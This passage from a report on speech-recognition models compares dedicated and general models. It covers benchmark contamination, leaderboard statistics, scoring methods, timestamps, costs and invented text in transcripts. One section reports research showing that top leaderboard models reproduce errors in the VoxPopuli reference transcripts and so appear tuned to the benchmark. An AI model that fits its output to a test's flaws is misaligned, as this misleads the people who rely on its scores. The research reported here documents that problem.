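Another problem is that models may have trained on public test sets. The risk is higher for recognisers that contain a language model, because language models are trained on much of the internet. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a popular collection of training text. They found the books containing 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences in the development and test sets of LibriSpeech, the standard audiobook test. They also found nearly a third of the English sentences in the development and test sets of Common Voice, for which volunteers read aloud sentences often taken from Wikipedia.

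To measure the effect, the researchers trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether their training data included LibriSpeech books, then built recognisers around them. The recognisers with contaminated language models gave higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, meaning those in the training data, but their error rates hardly changed. On the clean test recordings, the error rate for leaked sentences fell from 3.94 to 3.50 percent, but it fell by almost as much for sentences that had not leaked. On the harder recordings, the rate for leaked sentences rose slightly. Training on the text seems to help only a little when the recogniser still has to work from the sound.

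In August 2026, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues) reported a more serious problem. The researchers work for Hume AI, a voice-technology company that also publishes its own test sets. They tested eleven open models in cases where the audio alone could not justify the answer scored as correct. Their first experiment used mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. To find these, they looked for places where four speech recognisers all disagreed with the reference in the same way. This method found errors in 40 percent of clips, affecting about 3 percent of words. In a sample, human annotators had also marked 93 percent of the errors it found.

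A recogniser that relies on the audio should rarely reproduce these mistakes. The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli reproduced 18 to 30 percent of them, while the weaker models reproduced no more than about 10 percent. The six included Cohere Transcribe, Canary Qwen, Granite Speech and Parakeet TDT v2, but not Whisper, Voxtral Mini or Qwen3-ASR. In another experiment, the researchers silenced a number in the recording. The models most prone to filling in the missing number did so in up to about 40 percent of cases on LibriSpeech.

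These models could still transcribe the words. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that all six top scorers dropped the "Thank you" from a clip that opens "Thank you, Mr President", as the faulty reference does. When a synthetic voice with no connection to the Parliament read the same sentence, all eleven models included it. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of real VoxPopuli clips also removed most of the copying in five of the six. The models evidently respond to something in the sound of a VoxPopuli recording that signals which conventions the test rewards.

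It is unclear how the models came to copy errors. In the commonly used copy of VoxPopuli, 40 percent of the test speakers also appear in the training recordings, but the models copied no more errors for those speakers than for the rest. Developers may have trained on very similar material, or repeatedly chosen whichever version of a model scored best.

The effect on the rankings is modest but not negligible. If 3 percent of reference words are wrong, a model that copies 30 percent of the mistakes will have an error rate about 0.9 points lower than an otherwise equal model that transcribes those words correctly. VoxPopuli is one of the eight sets in the leaderboard's English average, so the average would fall by about 0.1 points. That is too little to explain Cohere Transcribe's two-point lead over Whisper, unless the other sets have the same problem, but it is twice the 0.05-point gap between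 Cohere Transcribe and Zoom's Scribe in second place. Lebryk and colleagues calculate that any model with an error rate below 3 percent on the uncorrected VoxPopuli must be copying errors.

The best defence against developers tuning models to a benchmark is a test set that the organisers keep private. In May, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced about 30 hours of private English recordings from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. The recordings cover scripted and conversational speech in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. Hugging Face publishes only broad averages, so that developers cannot tune their models to one accent or one supplier's recordings.

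It also leaves the private sets out of the default ranking. A researcher commenting on the announcement pointed out that both companies sell training data to developers of speech recognisers, and that a developer who had bought similar recordings would have an advantage. Hugging Face agreed, and said this was why users have to switch the private sets on. Keeping the sets private also prevents outsiders from checking the reference transcripts for the kinds of mistake found in VoxPopuli. The recordings are not fully private when commercial products are tested, because testing a hosted service means sending it the audio.

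### How small a lead means anything

Even with perfect references, the leaders are close enough for chance to affect their order. Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that researchers claim "state-of-the-art" results when their evidence supports only first place on average. The paper examines ten public leaderboards, including an October 2025 snapshot of the Open ASR Leaderboard in which the top model led the second by 0.11 points.

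Oh compared all 190 pairs among the top 20 systems and put the higher-ranked system of each pair through three easy tests. It had to win on at least five of the eight test sets. The order also had to hold when any single set was removed, and the average lead could not be tiny compared with how much the lead varied from one set to another. In 46 percent of pairs, the higher-ranked system failed at least one test. Only 9 percent of pairs showed a statistically significant difference.

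The second figure sounds worse than it is. Oh acknowledges that eight test sets provide very little data for a statistical test, so a real difference could easily go undetected. The tests also treat each set as one result and ignore the thousands of words inside it. Oh accepts that the average is a sensible way to find a good model, and objects only to describing one model as superior to another. A buyer can reasonably use the leaderboard to make a shortlist, but should not pay extra to get the first-place system instead of the fourth.

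A bootstrap is a standard way to check whether the gap between two systems on a test could be luck. Software draws recordings at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the gap. It repeats the whole process a thousand times or more. The middle 95 percent of the results form a confidence interval, and if that interval includes zero, the lead may be due to chance. Errors tend to be similar across recordings of the same speaker, so *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) recommends drawing whole blocks, such as all of a speaker's recordings, instead of single clips.

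In Mansoor and colleagues' quiet-room test of 73 messages, the confidence interval for GPT-Live-Transcribe ran from 6.3 to 8.3 percent. Seven of the other ten systems scored between 6.9 and 9.5 percent in their default settings. All the recordings came from one person, so the intervals leave out variation between speakers and are probably too narrow for anyone else. Artificial Analysis reports confidence intervals for its test of speaker labels, but its methodology includes none for AA-WER. Intervals matter when comparing dedicated and general models because the best of each are often less than a percentage point apart.

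### Scoring the words that matter

Names, doses and account numbers are a small share of the words people say, so a recogniser can get many of them wrong and its WER will barely change. In Mansoor and colleagues' English messages, 183 of 10,776 words belonged to names. Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed 81 percent of those correctly, compared with 91 percent of other words, and this difference added only about 0.2 percentage points to its WER.

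Voice Code Bench, a test from the company Besimple AI, directly measures whether transcripts preserve important items such as email addresses, file paths, product codes and dollar amounts. Its 300 recordings of people at work contain 1,482 of these values. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, report that Whisper's large version and Parakeet TDT v3 both had a WER of about 10 percent on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31 percent of the values and Parakeet 78.81 percent. Whisper lost about 190 values and Parakeet about 310, a difference that their WERs barely reflected.

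Vals AI, which also runs the test, found that recognisers got 98 to 99 percent of dates, plain numbers and percentages right, so most of the failures must involve other kinds of value. The best model, GPT-Live-Transcribe, preserved 91.36 percent of all values but succeeded on only 67.67 percent of tasks. These figures are consistent if a task requires every value in a clip to be right, because the average clip has about five. The task success rate is more relevant for a voice agent that books a flight or runs a command.

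Scoring values is harder than counting words because a program name, a dash and a word can appear in a transcript as symbols or spelled out, and both may be usable. Zhong and Bezzam therefore use a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge whether each value can be recovered from the transcript. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a judge more broadly, to decide whether a whole transcript preserves what the speaker meant. That kind of judge ought to distinguish between the two versions of the doctor's instruction.

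The score then depends on the judge, which is a weakness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models that compared pieces of text, and found that a judge repeated its earlier verdict 86 percent of the time. Different judges gave the same verdict only 76 percent of the time. Some also more often chose whichever answer came first. Asking the same judge several times and swapping the order of the answers reduces the randomness, but doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

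Voice Code Bench limits the problem in two ways. Deciding whether an email address is recoverable is a narrower task than deciding which of two texts is better, so judges should disagree less often. The benchmark also fixes the exact version of the judge and publishes the rubric and code, so anyone can rerun the scoring or try another judge. The judge is unlikely to explain an 8.5-point gap between two models, but it might explain a one-point gap.

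An older alternative counts word errors but penalises those on important words more heavily. *WER is Unaware* (2025), a study of conversations between patients and clinicians, lists one such variant of word error rate, called Semantic-WER. This method would penalise an error on "fifty" more than a stray "the" without needing a judge, but someone has to decide in advance which words are important, and "not" is easy to overlook.

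### Speakers and delays

WER also ignores who said what. Artificial Analysis measures this with word diarization error rate, the share of reference words that a system assigns to the wrong speaker or misses because it detects no one speaking at that moment. If a system assigns 12 of 200 words to the wrong speaker and detects no one speaking during another 4, its rate is 8 percent. The test uses 6.8 hours of audio from 97 English conversations and doesn't tell the systems how many people are speaking. The final score gives equal weight to conversations between two people, three or four, and five to eight. For a journalist interviewing one guest, the two-person figure is the most relevant.

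An older measure, diarization error rate, counts seconds instead of words. Artificial Analysis avoids it because transcription services supply times only for words, so the measure mostly reflects how precisely a service times them. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) supports this with a test in which randomly shifting the timestamps raised diarization error rate, although every word still had the right speaker. The shifts didn't change a combined measure that ignores timing and counts both wrong words and wrong speakers. Word diarization error rate checks only whether words are assigned to the right speaker, so a system could misspell every word and still get a perfect score.

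Tests of live transcription have to measure delay as well as accuracy, because a recogniser can usually make fewer errors by taking longer. Artificial Analysis plays each recording at normal speed while a separate program listens for the end of speech. The delay is the time between that program detecting the end of speech and the recogniser returning text that it will not revise. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) gives the first results, from June. Cartesia's Ink-2 was the most accurate, with a WER of 3.59 percent and a delay of 0.21 seconds. Deepgram's Flux was the fastest, with a delay of 0.02 seconds and a WER of 7.36 percent.

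Recognisers also send provisional text, which they may still change. On average, this text was only 0.7 points less accurate than the final version, but the error rate of Mistral's live Voxtral fell from 9.6 percent in the provisional text to 5.3 percent in the final version. A voice agent waiting for a "yes" can act on provisional text from most of these products, but relying on it for an account number would be unwise.

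Published delays are hard to compare because testers start timing at different moments. Artificial Analysis does not count the time its detector needs to decide that the speaker has finished. Mansoor and colleagues timed from the end of the audio to the final text and got typical delays of 0.31 to 0.76 seconds. For ElevenLabs' live model, which appears in both tests, they measured more than twice the 0.14 seconds that Artificial Analysis reports.

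## Dedicated transcription models against general models on the same audio

Artificial Analysis tests dedicated and general models on the same recordings for its AA-WER benchmark. In February 2026, it ranked ElevenLabs' dedicated Scribe v2 first, with an error rate of 2.3 percent. The next four models can also hold a conversation: Gemini 3 Pro (2.9 percent), Mistral's Voxtral Small (3.0), Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.1) and Gemini 3 Flash (3.2). On speeches in the European Parliament, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better than Scribe v2, at 1.7 percent against 1.8.

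Dedicated models have since become more accurate than general models. The table shows some results from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* as of 24 November 2026. The errors per hour again assume speech at 150 words a minute.

| Model | Type | Word error rate | Errors per hour of speech | Speed factor | Cost of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (Alibaba) | Dedicated | 1.7% | 150 | 20 | $169 |
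| Scribe v3 (ElevenLabs) | Dedicated | 1.9% | 170 | 56 | $200 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (Microsoft) | Dedicated | 2.0% | 180 | 342 | $100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (Google) | Dedicated | 2.6% | 230 | 103 | $300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | General | 2.8% | 250 | 9 | $1,089 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | General | 2.9% | 260 | 20 | $250 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | General | 3.4% | 310 | 92 | $66 |
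| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | General | 3.6% | 320 | 49 | $463 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash (Alibaba) | General | 13.5% | 1,220 | 85 | $91 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, was the most accurate general model on the full list of 68 entries. Fourteen entries had a lower error rate, all of them dedicated models. Fifty had a higher one, including OpenAI's GPT Transcribe (3.3 percent), Amazon Transcribe (4.1 percent) and every version of Whisper, so a buyer who picked a dedicated model at random would probably do worse than with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

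The gap between the best dedicated model and the best general model grew from 0.6 points in February to 1.1 in November, but the November list compares dedicated models released as recently as the autumn with general models from early 2026 or before, and has no results for Gemini 4 or GPT-6. The February gap is a better guide to how much accuracy a developer gains by specialising, because the two models were about the same age. A newer general model may have narrowed the gap since, though better reasoning or coding does not guarantee better transcription.

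Small changes between the two dates are weak evidence of a change in accuracy, because Artificial Analysis made its scoring more lenient in between. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from 3.2 to 2.9 percent under the same name.

General models also vary widely. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash made nearly five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro had an error rate of 4.9 percent. Dedicated models aren't all accurate either. The highest error rate on the list, 31.2 percent, belongs to Chirp, an old Google recogniser. The results don't support a general claim about how well chat assistants transcribe audio, because accuracy depends so heavily on the model behind the assistant.

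A general model has also ranked near the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard. In November 2025, Srivastav and colleagues named Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal-Instruct, which handles text, images and audio, as one of the three models with the lowest error rates in English, along with Canary Qwen and Granite Speech.

### What 1,000 hours of audio costs

At the prices Artificial Analysis lists, transcribing 1,000 hours of audio costs about $100 with MAI-Transcribe-2 ($1.67 per 1,000 minutes) and $1,089 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning ($18.15 per 1,000 minutes). Google charges for Gemini by the token, including the reasoning the model generates before it starts the transcript. Artificial Analysis calculates the Gemini price from the number of tokens a sample recording uses, so a customer's bill may differ.

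Setting Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning to low cuts its price by more than half and makes it five times as fast, but adds about 70 errors an hour. At that setting, it is less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and costs seven times as much.

The speed differences in the table matter less for an archive than for someone who has just finished a meeting and wants the transcript. Transcribing 1,000 hours of recordings one file at a time would take about three hours with MAI-Transcribe-2 and four and a half days with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a customer could shorten either wait by sending many files at once.

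Dedicated models are much cheaper than general models at the top of the list, but not everywhere. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs a third less than MAI-Transcribe-2 and is more accurate than every cheaper entry. Dedicated models range from free to about $1,340 for 1,000 hours. The most expensive, Reson8's Resonant-1, costs more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and makes more errors.

Correcting the errors can cost far more than the transcription. Suppose an editor takes ten seconds to fix each error. Flash-Lite makes about 126 more errors per hour of audio than MAI-Transcribe-2, so over 1,000 hours of audio the editor would spend an extra 350 hours to save $34. If nobody corrects the transcripts, as in a searchable archive, Flash-Lite does save the $34, but most people would probably pay that for better transcripts. MAI-Transcribe-2 is cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro and its transcripts take less time to edit.

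### Answering instead of transcribing

General models can do the wrong task when given a recording, because transcription is only one of many ways they can respond to it. For example, when Willison asked Voxtral Small to transcribe a recording, it replied with a joke about a pelican. Word error rate doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from mishearing.

*SpeechMapper* (2026) isolates this kind of failure by removing the audio. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model from Meta, the correct written transcripts of a standard audiobook test and asked it to repeat them. Its overall error rate was only 0.1 percent, but in nine cases the output contained more than twice as many errors as the sentence had words. In these cases the model had corrected the text or continued past its end, for example by completing a Bible passage.

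The best current general models seem to have mostly overcome this problem. Half of the AA-WER score comes from voice-assistant requests, which a chat model might answer instead of transcribing. An answer gets nearly every word wrong, so a model that answered one request in fifty would add about a percentage point to its total score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total is 2.8 percent, so it cannot be doing this often.

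However, Artificial Analysis instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to transcribe word for word. Google's *Audio understanding* guide recommends a similar prompt for the small Gemma 4 models, with instructions to output only the transcription, without line breaks, and to write numbers as digits. Someone who attaches a recording and types "what does this say?" may get a less literal result.

Developers who turn a general model into a speech recogniser can train it not to follow any instructions in the prompt. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* explains that Alibaba did this, though its model can still use the prompt as background information. Alibaba also gave the model a fixed output to use instead of making up words when a recording contains no speech.

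### Tidying and summarising

Chat models learn to write fluent prose, which is a disadvantage when they transcribe speech that isn't fluent. Removing a false start, for example, makes the transcript easier to read but less accurate.

Dedicated models now do the same thing by design. Google's *Audio transcription* guide gives examples from the Smart mode of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. In one, a speaker proposes inviting "Alice and, wait no, Bob and Carol", and the transcript mentions only Bob and Carol. In another, three spoken agenda items become a numbered list. Smart mode does not support speaker labels or word timestamps.

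Tidying is therefore no longer a fault of chat models alone. The remaining difference is how the customer controls it. A dedicated product has a documented setting, while a general model has to be asked in writing, and the result depends on how well it follows the request. Artificial Analysis' results suggest that the best general models follow a request for a verbatim transcript fairly closely, but its scoring ignores "um" and "uh", so models aren't penalized for leaving them out.

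### Stopping before the end

Every model has a limit on how much text it can produce in one response. A long transcript can reach that limit, and speaker labels and timestamps make it longer. *TagSpeech* (2026), which presents a recogniser that labels speakers, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro cut off their output in around 30 percent of the first 100 samples. The paper therefore compares its recogniser with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which listed speakers strictly one after another, even when they were talking at the same time and the prompt asked for overlapping segments.

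The *MOSS Transcribe Diarize Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of another recogniser, describes a similar problem. Gemini 3 Pro often failed to follow the required format for speaker labels on long recordings, and GPT-4o could not accept recordings that long. Both groups had their own models to promote, and neither tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they found the problem independently.

Plain transcripts are easier. The earnings calls in AA-WER last between 14 and 22 minutes, and Artificial Analysis splits them only for models that can't reliably handle the full length. Its list of those models includes Amazon's Nova 2 Pro and several dedicated products, but no version of Gemini, so early stopping is largely solved for the Gemini models on recordings of that length.

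Dedicated models also have length limits. OpenAI limits GPT-4o Transcribe to 2,000 output tokens, which is roughly 1,500 English words, or ten minutes of speech, so Artificial Analysis splits the calls into pieces of about nine minutes for it. Through Google's developer service, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe accepts up to an hour of audio. With speaker labels or word timestamps, the limit is 30 minutes, twice Google Cloud's limit for labelled files.

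### Drifting timestamps

General models have done worst at marking when each word was spoken. *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Microsoft's VibeVoice-ASR with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. In early trials on long recordings, Gemini's timestamps were badly wrong and it sometimes invented text, so the researchers gave it the audio in four-minute pieces, while VibeVoice-ASR received each recording whole.

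The three scores below are for meetings from the AMI collection in which each person wore a microphone. They differ only in the rule for counting a word as correct.

| Requirement | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | VibeVoice-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | 18.5% | 17.6% | 18.8% |
| Right word and speaker | 29.6% | 22.3% | 20.4% |
| Right word, speaker and approximate time | 38.4% | 63.7% | 20.8% |

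Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest word errors and came close to VibeVoice-ASR at telling speakers apart. Timing accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap between them. Gemini 3 Pro was worse at timing than the older Gemini, though better on the other two measures. Microsoft's researchers chose the tests, and a different prompt might have helped Gemini, but those factors alone are unlikely to explain a 43-point difference.

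A possible cause is that models are trained on few long recordings. *LongCap* (2026) reports experiments with models that timestamp each stretch of speech. When timestamps were measured from the start of the recording, the model failed completely to identify who spoke when beyond 20 minutes, the longest span in its training data. Measuring them from the start of each chunk avoided this failure but slightly increased word errors. On recordings of 50 to 78 minutes, the main LongCap model's word error rate stayed below 10 percent in every five-minute stretch. A model built on general-purpose parts can evidently produce accurate timestamps over an hour if its developers design for it.

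Whisper has trouble with timing as well. *REDDIT* (2026) tested it on recordings with long gaps between stretches of speech. The smallest Whisper version's average error in start times rose from 1.3 seconds to 7.3. Whisper large v3 got the words right more often than the other versions, but it was also the most likely to place speech more than five seconds from where it occurred. A good word error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether clicking on a quotation will play the right part of the recording.

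Some dedicated products, such as GPT Transcribe, avoid the problem by not offering timestamps. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises customers who need timestamps to stay with a model that supports them, such as Whisper. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe gives a timestamp for each word, but Google Cloud calls the feature experimental and warns that it makes the transcript less accurate.

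It is unclear whether newer general models have fixed their timing errors. Artificial Analysis' test of speaker labels covers only services with a built-in option for them and uses no written prompt, so in practice it excludes general models that must be prompted for labels. Until someone runs such a test on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 4, anyone who needs subtitles or clickable quotations has good reason to choose a dedicated product that supports them.

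### What a general model can add

The general knowledge that seems to help Voxtral Transcribe 3 with names should also help a general model with technical terms. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue*, from the health start-up Omi Health, supports this. Omi tested recognisers on about 80,500 words of conversation in British English and calculated a separate error rate for medical words. It recommends Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most accurate cloud services, with medical error rates below 3 percent. The recordings are public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and the result doesn't prove that medical knowledge made the Gemini models accurate. But it suggests that a specialised subject doesn't necessarily require a specialised recogniser.

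A general model also accepts any background the user supplies. This was a clear advantage when dedicated recognisers accepted a list of words at most, but Voxtral Transcribe 3 and at least one other dedicated model have caught up. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes this other model, which takes previous context, a choice of languages, special vocabulary and instructions for polishing the text. A CTC decoder first produces a rough transcript, which the software uses to apply the special vocabulary and to work out where in a long recording the context belongs. A language-model decoder then writes the final version.

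Microsoft used general models to train VibeVoice-ASR to use context. GPT-5 wrote dialogues full of unusual terms, and the keyword lists or background notes that a user might supply with them. A speech generator turned the dialogues into audio, and Microsoft discarded recordings that a recogniser could not transcribe accurately enough. This produced about 6,000 hours of training material that would have been very expensive to collect from real conversations.

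The benefit of context is sometimes modest. Free-form background raised GPT Transcribe's accuracy from 41.6 to 45.2 percent on a test of context use, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026). Long word lists may not help much either. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2.5 accepts up to 10,000 terms, but Google reports that its customers usually get the best results with no more than 100.

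Hints can also cause errors. OpenAI advises customers to check that GPT Transcribe doesn't insert a suggested keyword that nobody said. In a medical setting, for example, a list of likely drugs could lead the model to transcribe a mumbled word as a drug nobody mentioned. A general model with a page of background in its prompt presumably has the same problem, and the user has fewer ways to test for it.

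A general model's most durable advantage is that one request can produce a transcript, a translation and a summary. OpenAI's dedicated models split up even the transcription features. Its *Transcription* guide recommends GPT Transcribe for ordinary recordings, a version of GPT-4o Transcribe for speaker labels, and the original Whisper service for word timestamps or translation into English. A customer who wants all of these has to use three models and combine their output.

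If a summary made in a single request gives the wrong price for the merger, the journalist can't tell whether the error came from recognizing the speech or from summarizing it, unless she also asked for the transcript. She can instead get a transcript from MAI-Transcribe-2 for ten cents and give it to a chat model, which needs far less computing to process an hour of speech as text than as audio. The chat model then misses the speaker's tone of voice and inherits any transcription errors, but she can check its summary against the transcript.

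### Why general-model companies sell separate transcription models

Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe six months after its general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came second in the February ranking. Accuracy was probably not the reason, since the dedicated model's error rate in November was 2.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 2.8 percent, a difference of about 18 errors in an hour of speech. But Gemini 3.5 Transcribe is 11 times as fast and costs little more than a quarter as much.

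Another reason is live transcription. Captions and voice agents need each phrase within a second or so, which rules out a model that reasons at length before writing. Google sells a live version of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and cites an error rate of 4.0 percent for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that live services cost between $2 and $17 per 1,000 minutes in June.

Businesses that build transcription into their own software also need output in a fixed format. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe can return each word as a separate record with its speaker, start time and end time, which a program can use directly. A program that relies on a general model has to handle output that changes layout or stops halfway, as Gemini 3 Pro's did in the MOSS and TagSpeech tests. Billing can also be simpler with a dedicated model. OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute for GPT Transcribe, so a call centre can predict its bill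 from the length of its calls.

A company that already has a general audio model can make a separate recogniser comparatively cheaply. Alibaba trained the encoder for Qwen3-ASR on about 40 million hours of speech with machine-made transcripts, then trained the whole model on three trillion tokens of audio, images and text. These two stages were the same as for its general model, Qwen3-Omni. Alibaba then turned the result into a recogniser by training it on a much smaller set of transcribed speech, followed by reinforcement learning on about 50,000 recordings. The larger version has only about two billion parameters, which keeps it cheap to run.

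SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also built its recogniser on the audio model behind its voice assistant (*Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0*, 2026). When the recogniser came out in September, it had the lowest error rate of the 32 live transcription models that Artificial Analysis had tested. On recorded audio, its error rate was 2.3 percent in November, at the same price as MAI-Transcribe-2.

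A dedicated transcription model is not always the better deal. Amazon Transcribe costs almost twice as much as Amazon's general model, Nova 2 Pro, and lowers the error rate from 4.9 to 4.1 percent. Alibaba's general model, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, is cheaper than its dedicated model, Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview, and four times as fast, but it makes eight times as many errors.

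## Where speech recognition fails

Even when a system's average error rate is only 2 or 3 percent, its errors are concentrated in long or noisy recordings and in the speech of particular groups of people. A few of the errors are whole sentences that nobody said.

### Invented sentences

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023 on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper's invented text tended to change between runs, so the researchers transcribed every recording twice and looked for places where the two versions differed and ran longer than the reference transcript. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses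 any invented text that was the same both times.

The rest of the transcript was often accurate. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper continued with a recipe, a different one in each run. When a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. The researchers judged 38 percent of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19 percent, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 percent, and false signs of authority, such as web links and thanks to viewers, in 8 percent.

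In October 2024, the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that hospitals were using Whisper despite OpenAI's warning against using it in "high-risk domains". More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, which estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million medical visits. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but Nabla erased the original audio, so nobody could check a doubtful sentence against the recording. Because consultations are confidential, it was hard for the reporters to find out whether any patients had been harmed.

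The engineers and researchers they interviewed described far higher rates than 1.4 percent. One found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. The two figures are compatible because he counted whole transcripts, while Koenecke and colleagues counted recordings that averaged ten seconds. If every ten seconds of speech had a 1.4 percent chance of producing invented text, a 20-minute recording would have about an 80 percent chance of producing some.

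Whisper had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings and only 12 still produced invented text. They found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. This was a weak test of the other products, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed, and another recogniser might fail on different ones.

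### Why silence turns into text

Much of the invented text in transcripts appears where nobody is speaking. For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran the large version of Whisper on 301,317 sound files with no speech or music. The model produced text for 40 percent of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" accounted for 35 percent of the invented text, and some of the rest was credits for volunteer subtitlers.

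These phrases probably come from Whisper's training on online audio, where a video's subtitles often end with thanks or a credit while music plays or nothing is audible. The sound seems to have little influence on which phrase appears. When the researchers cut or extended the same sounds to different lengths, at most 31 percent of the invented phrases matched the original ones. When the audio contains too little to guide the decoder, it writes familiar text, and each word makes the next one more likely.

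Long pauses are risky even in ordinary speech. *Careless Whisper* found that 41 percent of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15 percent for other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the recordings from other speakers.

Common tests hide the problem because they use recordings cut to the parts with speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) searched several collections for clips where Whisper repeated itself at length or wrote words when a speech detector found no voice. These were 0.4 percent of clips in GigaSpeech, one of the sets behind the Open ASR Leaderboard, and 55 percent in AudioSet, which also draws on YouTube but isn't cut to speech.

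Zolkepli argues that newer recognisers may inherit the fault from Whisper. Developers often create training data by running Whisper on unlabelled speech and deleting transcripts that look invented. This removes bad examples, but it also leaves the new model with hardly any recordings whose correct transcript is empty. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT v3 and Canary 1B v2 were trained on a collection made this way. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli tested only Whisper and adaptations of it, and NVIDIA added non-speech audio to Canary's training to counter the problem.

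### Newer recognisers

Whisper's faults still matter because so many people use it. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million monthly downloads of its large version, eight times as many as Parakeet TDT v3 had. But other recognisers also invent text.

The best evidence on invented text comes from companies' earnings calls. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, ran four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA models on 119 hours of calls and selected the clips on which the seven disagreed most. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 of these clips and marked any words that matched nothing in the audio. Every model had invented text in at least 21 percent of them, including 24 percent for Whisper's large v3 and 34 percent for Parakeet TDT v2. Models from a different developer or with a transducer decoder can therefore still invent text.

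The researchers chose difficult clips, so these rates don't represent everyday use, but they do set a minimum for the overall rate. The calls contained about 57,000 clips, and even if none of the others had any invented text, the overall rate would be 1.5 percent for Whisper and 2.1 percent for Parakeet. Most of the inventions were only a stray "you", "okay" or "thank you". But GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used to grade severity, rated more than a quarter of the inventions from each of these two models as seriously distorting the meaning.

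On standard test recordings, some newer recognisers almost never invent text. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR did so in 0.014 percent of English recordings, or about one in 7,000. It invented text in 0.12 percent of recordings in Chinese dialects and 0.35 percent of those that mixed languages. Qwen3-Omni, the general model from which Alibaba made Qwen3-ASR, did slightly better in English but invented text in 1.8 percent of the mixed-language recordings, five times as often. In this case, the extra training for transcription seems to have helped most with the hardest speech.

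Speech recognition models can still produce text when given only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested models on noise clips whose correct transcript was empty. Qwen3-ASR produced text for 25 percent of them, although Alibaba had trained it to give a fixed output when it detects no speech. The study's own model produced text for 4.5 percent, but its developers had selected the clips.

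Speech models can also invent text when the audio is noisy. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested a small Voxtral model and an older Alibaba model, Qwen2-Audio. Both rarely invented text on parliamentary speeches, but the rate reached 20 percent on phone calls. The study identified invented text partly by the transcript's error rate, so some of that 20 percent may be badly misheard speech instead.

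### Keeping a recogniser quiet

The simplest remedy is to remove the silence and noise before transcription, using a small program called a voice activity detector. In a 2025 study, Barański and colleagues compared this with other remedies by adding up to 30 seconds of other sounds before or after clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

| Remedy | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
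| Whisper's own setting for skipping silence | 39.8% |
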